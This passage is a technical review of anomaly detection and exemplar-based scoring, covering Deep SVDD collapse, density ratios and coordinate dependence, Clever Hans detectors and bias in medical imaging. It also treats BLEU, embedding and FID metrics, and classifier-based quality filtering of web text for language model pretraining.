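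But a network that sends every input to $c$ makes the first term zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they showed how easily it can happen. If training can also move the center, it can set all the network's weights to zero, so that every input gets the same output, and move the center to that output. Fixing the center does not prevent collapse if the network has bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input, because the network can produce $c$ from those constants alone. Activation functions that level off at a nonzero value cause the same problem, because a unit that has reached its limit for every exemplar acts as a constant.

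To prevent collapse, Ruff and colleagues set $c$ to the network's average output before training, removed the bias terms and used unbounded activation functions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) later added penalties to the loss that discourage collapse.

These measures address complete collapse, but the loss still rewards the network for discarding any difference between exemplars. No term rewards it for keeping a feature that would reveal a bad item. The 200 answers share a courteous tone but differ in their facts, so a network could lower its loss by ignoring the facts.

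Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by training it on one class of images and treating the other nine classes as anomalies. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image. Guessing would give 50%. Deep SVDD averaged about 95% on the handwritten digits of MNIST but only about 65% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. On frogs, deer and trucks, a simple density estimate did better than the network. The frog and deer images rated most normal had similar colors overall, and most truck photographs were divided into street and sky. The simple method may therefore have recognized typical backgrounds as much as frogs or trucks.

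### The contrast set that nobody chose

Another kind of detector estimates the density $p(x)$ and flags any item whose density is below a threshold, often set so that 95% of the exemplar distribution lies above it. With enough data, SVDD can approximate the same boundary if a suitable similarity function replaces plain distance. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution, and a density threshold picks the one with the smallest volume, so the result depends on how engineers measure volume.

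Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that finding this region is the same problem as classifying the exemplars against a reference measure, which is the rule that assigns volumes. To see why, mix the exemplars with artificial items drawn from a reference distribution $u$, using $t$ artificial items for every exemplar. At a point $x$, exemplars outnumber artificial items exactly when

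$$p(x) > t\,u(x), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p(x)}{u(x)} > t$$

The best classifier accepts $x$ exactly where $p(x)/u(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which is the density-ratio rule with $u$ as the contrast distribution. If $u$ is uniform, the rule is a density threshold, and raising the threshold has the same effect as adding artificial items. A density threshold, like any ranking by $p(x)$ alone, therefore implies a contrast set in which a 900-word answer is as common as a 90-word one.

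Steinwart and colleagues also proved that, leaving aside ties at the threshold, a classifier's error on this artificial problem approaches the minimum if and only if the region it accepts approaches the right one. Engineers who accept the reference measure can therefore compare detectors without any real anomalies.

Chong and colleagues point out that a uniform reference works poorly when there are many features. Suppose the normal items fill the largest ball that fits inside a cube. With two features, 79% of uniform random points in the cube land in the ball. With ten features, 0.25% do, and with twenty, about one in 40 million do. Nearly all the artificial items are then far outside the ball, so a classifier can reject them without learning where the ball's surface is. For photographs, the uniform items look like television static, and learning to reject static doesn't help a classifier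 recognize a cracked bottle.

### Changing the units can reverse the ranking

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a fifth of the approved answers have 50 to 100 words and the rest have 100 to 500, with lengths spread evenly within each range. The density is 0.2/50, or 0.004 per word, in the lower range and 0.8/400, or 0.002 per word, in the upper one. Now let the company record the natural logarithm of the length. For any smooth, invertible change of coordinate $z = f(x)$,

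$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Changing the variable from $x$ to $f(x)$ lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it brings them closer together. For the logarithm, $f'(x) = 1/x$, so the new density at $\log x$ is $x$ times the old density at $x$.

| Answer | Density per word | Density per unit of log length |
|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 300 words | 0.002 | 0.60 |

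The short answer was twice as dense as the long one and is now half as dense, even though the answers have not changed and either recorded number can be calculated from the other. If the company records each answer's percentile instead, all percentiles are equally common by definition, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between the answers.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, used this formula to show that the problem remains even when the model's density is exactly correct. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an item counts as an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Density thresholds violate this principle. If the density is positive everywhere and the possible items form a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible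 change of coordinates can make each item's density equal its score. With two or more features, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal item and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh also built an example from colored pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, and the few white ones stand out. But the black pixels are spread over a range of color values a thousand times as large as the range for the white pixels, so the two groups have about the same density. A density threshold flags only a particular dark gray, which a viewer would hardly notice.

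These constructions use coordinates chosen to mislead the detector. Nobody chooses coordinates that way in practice, so the constructions don't show that a sensible choice of features will fail. But engineers rarely justify their choice of coordinates, and camera settings, image processing and downsampling all transform the data before it reaches the detector.

Comparing the exemplars with a contrast set removes this dependence. Suppose the density of old replies is 0.005 per word at 75 words and 0.001 at 300. The ratios of exemplar density to old-reply density are then 0.8 and 2. Switching to log length multiplies both densities at a given length by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same. But the designers then have to specify what they expect anomalies to look like.

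The formula applies to continuous data. A text's probability does not depend on units, but it does depend on which texts count as the same item. If a company counts ten wordings of one apology separately, each may have only a tenth of the apology's total probability.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers, which are simpler images, higher likelihoods than they gave CIFAR-10's own test photographs. An anomaly detector that flags images with low likelihood would therefore have rated the house numbers as more normal than the test photographs of animals and vehicles.

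Nalisnick's group soon proposed an explanation based on the difference between the most probable items and typical ones. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with $D$ dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{D}$ away from it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that distance would be about 55. An item with a very high density can therefore be atypical, so the group suggested flagging log densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

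Others argued that the models estimated the density badly. Another proposal was to divide the likelihood by the probability implied by an image compressor, in effect using the compressor as the contrast distribution. Compressors give simple images short codes, which correspond to high probabilities, so the division offsets some of the advantage that simple images have.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that better estimation could not guarantee success, because even the true density depends on the coordinates. The test for typical items has the same weakness, since every item passes it in coordinates that make the distribution uniform. They offer this dependence on coordinates only as a possible explanation of the 2019 result. Another group assumed that the distributions of animal photographs and house-number photographs never overlap. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero,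 so estimation error would be the cause of the failure. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. This weakens the other group's argument but does not show how much of the original failure came from the choice of coordinates.

Detectors that work by reconstruction also tend to favor simple images. An autoencoder compresses an image, rebuilds it and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. A blank image is easy to rebuild, so it can get a low score even if no exemplar was blank. Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, identified this bias and instead trained a classifier to tell the exemplars from corrupted copies of them, a contrast set the designers chose deliberately.

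### Detectors that use the wrong pixels

A detector can also catch most anomalies by relying on features that have little to do with them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looked for it in three kinds of detector: a kernel density estimate, which scores an image by its distances to the exemplars; an autoencoder; and a deep one-class model that used features from a network already trained to classify images.

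They used corrupted handwritten digits and MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material in which people have marked the defective pixels. For each anomaly score, they traced backward through the detector to find the pixels that contributed most. They then compared those pixels with the true defect, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. These are the MVTec categories with the largest gap between detection and explanation for each detector:

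| Detector | Product | Detection (AUC, %) | Match with the true defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 |

One bottle image showed a large contamination in the center, but the autoencoder's score came mostly from fine details near the edge. For a broken zipper, the deep model relied more on the border between the fabric and the white background than on the opening in the zipper.

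Kauffmann and colleagues traced these errors more to the detectors' structure than to the exemplars. In high dimensions, for example, the distances between images become nearly equal, so the kernel estimate roughly measures distance from the average exemplar. The ordinary stripes in a piece of wood can then contribute more to its score than small holes do. The average of the three detectors' standardized scores matched the true defects better than the deep model alone did, but detected fewer of them.

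A detector can be reliable despite a poor match, since one small part of a defect may be enough to identify it. A later study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), therefore tested what happens to a detector when conditions change. The detector, D2Neighbors, measures how far an image's pixels are from those of its nearest neighbors in the training set. It did well on five MVTec categories, but part of its score came from fine-grained noise in the background. The researchers then replaced the software routine that shrinks the photographs with a better one that smooths out such noise.

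The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The noise had raised every image's anomaly score, so without it many defective products scored below the threshold. PatchCore, a more advanced detector, also got worse. It compares small patches of a new image with a stored collection of normal patches, using features from a network pretrained on other images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

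| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing, with a blur layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The blur layer removes fine-grained noise before the detector processes the image. It worked because the researchers already knew which irrelevant feature was affecting the detector. Resetting the threshold on normal images from the new routine might also have recovered some of the loss, but only if somebody had noticed the change, which tests on the original images did not reveal.

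Hospitals face a similar change whenever they use a different scanner. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on about 3,000 brain scans from healthy people. Most detectors that reconstruct the image were significantly worse at finding large lesions in scans from unfamiliar scanners. Most detectors that compare features from a pretrained neural network, including PatchCore, were largely unaffected. However, these feature-based detectors struggled with small lesions even on familiar scanners, and PatchCore's false-alarm rate varied considerably between groups of healthy people.

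### Groups missing from the normal set

All six detectors in the brain-scan study also flagged more healthy tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. The training scans came from both sexes and from people aged 6 to 89. Adding healthy scans helped only modestly, so Frotscher and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were a bigger limitation than the amount of data.

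In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on chest X-rays of healthy patients only, drawn from three large collections. They varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images constant. The test sets contained equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients.

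They also had to change the usual measure of performance. Computing the AUC separately for men and women would not reveal that a detector gives all women higher anomaly scores, because the ranking among women might still be good. In a hospital that uses one threshold for everybody, such a detector would send many more healthy women for unnecessary tests. Meissen and colleagues therefore calculated the share of diseased patients detected across the whole population and the share of false alarms within each group.

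Performance for a group rose almost linearly with its share of the training set. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for women was about 0.09 higher when all the training examples were women than when none were. For men, the difference was about 0.05. The researchers could predict the results for mixed training sets from the two extremes, with an average error of about 0.006. The relationship was weaker for race, and the makeup of the training set had little effect on the results for white patients.

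Equal representation did not remove the gaps. With half of the training images from each sex, the models still performed significantly better on men in all three collections. They performed better on older patients than on younger ones in two of the three, and better on younger patients in the third. Performance dropped more for patients in two disadvantaged groups. A group's share of the exemplars therefore explains only part of its disadvantage. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups' normal anatomy is harder for the models to learn.

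Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, tried to remove group differences from the representation. They trained a second network to predict a sensitive attribute from Deep SVDD's output, and trained the Deep SVDD network to make that prediction fail. This method can work only for attributes the designers have named and recorded. It may also remove useful information if the attribute affects what healthy tissue looks like.

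### What added outliers teach

The usual remedy is to add some anomalies to the training data. Tax and Duin already used negative examples to tighten the ball around the data. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues popularized a version called outlier exposure, in which a large collection of unrelated items stands in for anomalies that nobody has yet seen. Deep SAD, an extension of Deep SVDD, adds a term for $m$ labeled anomalies $z_j$. In simplified form, its loss is

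$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{1}{\|\phi(z_j;W)-c\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the anomalies count. Sending everything to $c$ now makes the second term infinite, so even one labeled anomaly rules out the original collapse. The network also has to keep some feature that separates the anomalies from the exemplars, but the loss does not specify which one.

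Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how training on such anomalies affects detection. They compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, giving Deep SAD one kind of anomaly in training and testing both methods on that kind and all the others. In a dataset of radio signals, where the training anomalies resembled normal signals, adding them raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost zero to above 93%. Detection of two other kinds, which were unlike the training anomalies, fell by more than 50%.

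Anomalies used in training did less harm when they looked very different from the normal data. In a dataset of clothing pictures, with tops as the normal class and sneakers as the training anomalies, detection rose to 80% or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and stayed fairly stable for everything else. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data cause larger changes in the scores, and that these changes affect other anomalies unevenly. Using both shirts and sneakers as training anomalies improved detection of most kinds of clothing but still made trousers harder to detect.

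Artificial anomalies can be more varied than the few real ones available. Disyre, the best detector overall in the brain-scan study, is trained on altered images of healthy people. It still missed more small and faint lesions than large ones, and it performed worse on images from unfamiliar scanners.

Anomalies can also influence a detector that never trains on them. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) points out that researchers often train on normal images alone but use abnormal ones to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Frotscher and colleagues, for example, set each detector's threshold using scans with the same types of lesion as the final test. They did this openly, and it is standard practice, but a hospital looking for an unknown disease could not set a threshold this way.

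The company could easily collect encyclopedia articles as outliers. However, a detector could tell them from the 200 answers by greetings and apologies alone, so a polite answer with the wrong refund rule would probably pass. Approved answers with one fact changed would make better outliers, because the detector couldn't use tone to tell the two sets apart. But if every change were to a refund deadline, the radio signal results suggest that the detector could get worse at catching other mistakes.

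## Scoring by similarity to exemplars and filtering training text for quality

Instead of using a one-class model, the company could also grade each new answer by how closely it matches an approved answer to the same question. This score depends only on resemblance to the approved answer, whereas a classifier's density ratio also favors items unlike the contrast set. AI developers use closeness to a reference mainly as a reward in training, and they use density ratios to choose the web pages that language models learn from.

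### Word overlap as a reward

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares an answer with a reference by counting the sequences of one to four words that they share:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the answer's length and $r$ is the reference's length. Suppose the reference is "You can return the item within 30 days". The false answer "You can return the item within 90 days" shares 7 of its 8 words, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 4 of its 6 three-word sequences and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences, so it scores 0.71. "We accept returns for thirty days" is correct, but it shares only the word "days" and scores zero, or slightly more with the usual smoothing.

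The first factor penalizes short answers. Against a 200-word reference, a correct 50-word answer can score at most $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Words that are not in the reference lower the other factor. BLEU therefore favors answers close to the reference in length and wording.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU matched people's preferences surprisingly often on open-ended answers, for which researchers had long considered it too crude. They took 889 prompts for which users had compared two chatbot answers, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the users' preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and about 76% to 78% for two strong reward models.

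Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the chatbot answers. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

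Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with another language model as the judge.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references (SFT) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
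| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random numbers | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

BLEU probably works this well because every prompt has its own reference. An answer about the world's population in 2000 scores higher if it contains the figure 6.1, so matching the reference's wording partly means matching its facts. Overlap with the company's 200 answers would reflect factual accuracy in this way only for the questions they already answer. For any other question, it would mostly measure style.

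The trained Qwen models also came to favor opening phrases that a reader of the references would not have predicted. The 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the phrase appears in under 1% of the references. The version trained with a reward model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Neither opener was common in the Llama models' answers, so Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a slight tendency already present in Qwen.

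### Similarity between embeddings

Comparing embeddings instead of words avoids penalizing paraphrases. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) bases its reward on the cosine similarity between a model's output $y$ and a reference $y^*$:

$$s = \frac{f(y)\cdot f(y^*)}{\|f(y)\|\,\|f(y^*)\|}, \qquad R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

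Here $f$ is the embedding and $\tau$ is a minimum similarity, which the model already reaches after some initial fine-tuning. If $\tau$ is 0.8, an output with a similarity of 0.9 earns half the maximum reward. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) uses a similar reward but takes its references from a stronger "parent" model. The smaller model then earns the highest reward by staying close to the parent's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

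This kind of reward cannot penalize a difference that barely changes the embedding. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) points out that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have very similar embeddings. The company might find that "30 days" and "90 days" do too. The paper also compares several ways of scoring how alike two instructions are, and simple word matching beat both embeddings and language models.

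BERTScore matches each token of the answer to the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It calculates recall the same way, but matches each token of the reference to the answer, and the final score combines the two. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore to reward open-ended answers.

BERTScore did not work well as a training signal in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. Training on pairs of attempts chosen by BERTScore barely changed the score, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and detail. When a language model judged the gist or the details instead, both improved substantially, even though BERTScore fell.

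Using recall as a reward favors longer output, because extra text can add a match but never remove one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. When the reward was recall, the model wrote too many critiques, which raised the reward but lowered its benchmark results. A score that combined precision and recall worked until the model began to repeat identical critiques.

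In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model naming the emotions in a recording produced long lists of emotion words. The metric ignored synonyms, so adding them didn't lower the score, and each new word gave the model another chance to match the reference. The researchers added a penalty that depended on how many words the model and the reference each used.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers who build image generators usually compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Their main metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes each image through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of those features for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated ones, then

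$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and the score is zero only when the two sets have the same means, standard deviations and correlations.

The network learned its features from ImageNet, a photograph collection whose categories include seat belts and bow ties but not people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) traced which parts of generated portraits most affected FID. On average, these parts were outside the face, typically where the network had detected an object such as a seat belt.

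Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to improve FID without improving any image. They generated 250,000 portraits, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize FID. Then they drew 50,000 portraits from the set, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, and the same procedure lowered it by 72% for pictures of places. Researchers would normally call such a drop a breakthrough, but portraits with high weights had visible flaws about as often as those with low weights. When the distance was recomputed with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4% for the portraits. Most of the gain in FID had come from matching the mix of ImageNet objects in the real photographs.

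The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN learns with the help of a network already trained on ImageNet. Its portraits had about the same FID as those of another generator, StyleGAN2, but more of them had distorted faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for monitoring a training run or comparing small changes to one model. It becomes misleading when the models or training methods are very different.

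Newer work trains generators on the distance directly. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), this consistently improved the images, so the metric carries useful information. But the best generators now get a better FID than real validation photographs, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Generators trained with newer features produced better-looking images but often had a worse FID. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) calls this pattern "sign reversal". It also appears when developers use more sampling steps, which improves each image but worsens FID. As one remedy, *AdvFD* (2026) keeps updating the feature network during training so that it detects differences a fixed network would miss.

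### Filters for web text, from GPT-3 onward

Language models learn mostly from crawled web pages, many of which are boilerplate, spam or fragments of code. Developers therefore train a classifier to distinguish a small curated collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that score highest. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, with some randomness so that a few low-scoring pages survived. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard part of building large models. Developers' choice of exemplars has changed considerably since GPT-3.

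| Filter | Exemplars |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit |
| PaLM, RedPajama (2023–24) | Wikipedia and books |
| LLaMA (2023) | Wikipedia |
| DCLM (2024) | Synthetic instructions and answers, and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that a language model rated highly for educational value |
| UltraFineWeb (2025) | Instruction data, textbooks, synthetic textbooks, selected web pages and pages with high ratings from a language model |

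FineWeb-Edu's classifier also learned from pages with low ratings, so it is not strictly a positive-only method. A language model rated the pages, and its instructions defined quality as usefulness for teaching from primary school to grade school.

*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes how the developers of UltraFineWeb, the training data for a family of small models, chose their exemplars. They thought that picking exemplars by hand introduced subjective bias, so they added each candidate set to the final training data of a nearly finished model with a billion parameters, and kept the sets that improved its results most. Each test takes 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. Models trained on UltraFineWeb averaged 45.9 on nine English benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb, the unfiltered source of both.

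### School newspapers under the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing the first of these filters favored. OpenAI had not released the filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description as a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web. It classified new text correctly about 92% of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data.

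Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following:

- a doubling of local home values
- a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree
- a 14-point increase in the share of residents in urban areas
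- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects are individually modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a difference of about 11 points between a school in an entirely rural county and one of the same size in an entirely urban county where homes cost four times as much and the share of graduates is 34 points higher.

Together, the school and neighborhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. They are also closely related, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Home values and rural location were no longer significant when Gururangan and colleagues added the local Republican vote share to the analysis. The schools were also not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

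Features of the articles themselves had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. An essay about a student's own life would therefore tend to score badly, even if the student wrote it well.

The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as high as those from reliable ones, and some pieces of COVID disinformation scored above 0.9. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was 0.12. The score depended far more on the essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays about advertising and 0.05 for essays about group travel, perhaps because the travel question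 invited personal stories. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, the filter scored nonfiction and novels higher than poetry and plays.

The study by Gururangan and colleagues shows that the filter learned the subjects and style of professional publishing, which are the most consistent differences between its exemplars and the rest of the web. They did not train a language model on the filtered text, so the study does not show how these preferences affect a model's behavior.

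### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the exemplars

Many developers assume that a filter finds web pages like the exemplars, and that they would train on the exemplars if they had enough of them. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested this assumption. They used RedPajama-V2, a web crawl of 32 trillion tokens, as the contrast set. Their exemplar sets included OpenOrca, three million instructions and answers; KnowledgePile, a million knowledge-heavy web documents; and the questions from ARC-Easy, a science test for schoolchildren.

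For each exemplar set, they converted documents to embeddings of 384 numbers and trained a logistic regression to distinguish exemplars from the crawl. They kept the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the crawl and trained a 350-million-parameter language model on it. They varied $k$ but always kept enough text that the model never saw a document twice. They measured the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the exemplar set, which is how badly it predicted that text.

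Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, although the strictest setting lowered it again when the exemplars were mathematical web pages. For every exemplar set except ARC-Easy, the loss on the exemplars fell at first but then rose as filtering became stricter. It should have kept falling if filtering worked by finding text like the exemplars. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as exemplars, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the exemplars worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

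As in SFT, the loss reflects a KL divergence, here between the exemplars and the text the model learned from. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering makes the training text less like the exemplars. Models with 350 million parameters are far from perfect learners, so the loss is only a rough measure of the divergence.

The density ratio explains how this can happen. Suppose there are two kinds of document:

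| | Density among the exemplars | Density in the crawl | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Kind B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Kind B is more typical of the exemplars, where it is 2.5 times as common as kind A. But the classifier ranks A first, because A is so rare in the crawl. A filter that keeps only documents with a ratio above 10 discards all of kind B. A cutoff of 2 keeps both kinds, but in the crawl's proportions, with 20 documents of kind B for each one of kind A, instead of the exemplars' 2.5.

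Importance sampling does reproduce them, because it draws each document in proportion to its ratio. For A this gives 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, and for B it gives 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05. Nait Saada and colleagues tried a version called CRISP with OpenOrca as the exemplar set. The resulting models predicted OpenOrca's text better than models trained on filtered text, but scored lower on benchmarks. When ARC-Easy's own questions were the exemplars, importance sampling improved both measures.

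A strict filter therefore in effect drops the exemplars that resemble ordinary web pages. To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily while the loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The U-shaped curve is the average of such opposite trends. The high-scoring groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding. Fine-tuning a larger model on only the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy results, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

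In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues compared filtered text with a supposedly unlimited supply of exemplars. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated this selection as a new exemplar set. Then they trained a second classifier on that set and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new exemplar set.

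They conclude that filtered data can be better than the exemplars, but the "exemplars" in this comparison were web pages that had passed a looser filter, so the result shows mainly that a stricter filter did better. Every page in the top 20% has the same density ratio, since it is exactly five times as common there as in the whole crawl, so an ideal classifier would score them all equally. The second ranking must therefore come from the limits of logistic regression, which gives higher scores to pages farther from its boundary.

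### Removing noise or importing a taste

Nait Saada and colleagues defend quality filters on the grounds that they remove bad text. Because the crawl contains so much noise, exemplars that resemble it are likely to be worse than the rest, and a filter that drops them may keep text that is better overall than its exemplars. Critics object that a filter imposes the standards of whoever wrote the exemplars, an argument Gururangan and colleagues make explicitly.

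One way to decide between these views is to test whether high-scoring text is better to learn from in general. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test called data-conditioning. A clean dataset passes if a model trained on it predicts a dirty dataset better than a model trained on the dirty dataset does. This could not happen with unlimited data and perfect training, but noisy text can slow real training down.

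They first confirmed that the test can detect noise by making increasingly dirty versions of RedPajama-V2, scrambling the words in a growing share of the documents. Training on cleaner versions generally improved predictions on dirtier ones. Text ranked by the OpenOrca filter showed no such order. Pages with middling scores were better training data than the bottom 30%, even for predicting the bottom 30%, which supports the claim that the filter removes noise. But middling pages were also better than the top 5% for predicting the top 5%, so by this test a strict filter selects for something other than cleanliness.

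The OpenOrca filter selected partly for length. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in the crawl, so the classifier learned to favor short documents. GPT-3's filter favored long ones, although both classifiers follow the same principle. Nait Saada and colleagues describe their fix in two ways, as using only longer exemplars and as using shorter web pages for comparison. Either would narrow the difference in length that the classifier had learned.

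Filters with different exemplars also discard different text. The bottom tenth of the crawl under one filter was quite different in the embedding from the bottom tenth under another, which would be surprising if all the filters were removing the same noise. No exemplar set was best on every benchmark. *MiniCPM4* reports similarly mixed results for FineWeb-Edu, which raised ARC-Easy scores by 10.8 points compared with unfiltered text but lowered scores on five of the nine benchmarks, mostly those about everyday situations.

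The benchmark gains that support the defense may result from filters favoring text that looks like an exam. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web pages and scored everything with four filters. One of them, DCLM's classifier, placed every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages makes them about 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in the training data of OLMo 2, which used DCLM's classifier, compared with 1% for its predecessor, which used a different filter. Some matches are false positives because a few questions are too generic to identify.

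Godey and colleagues also built a filter meant to avoid this bias. They trained a classifier on a language model's ratings of pages for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. The classifier did not rank the hidden questions especially high. Models trained on the filtered text tended to beat their competitors when another language model judged samples of ordinary writing, but they did worse on benchmarks. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that other training choices may explain some of that gap.

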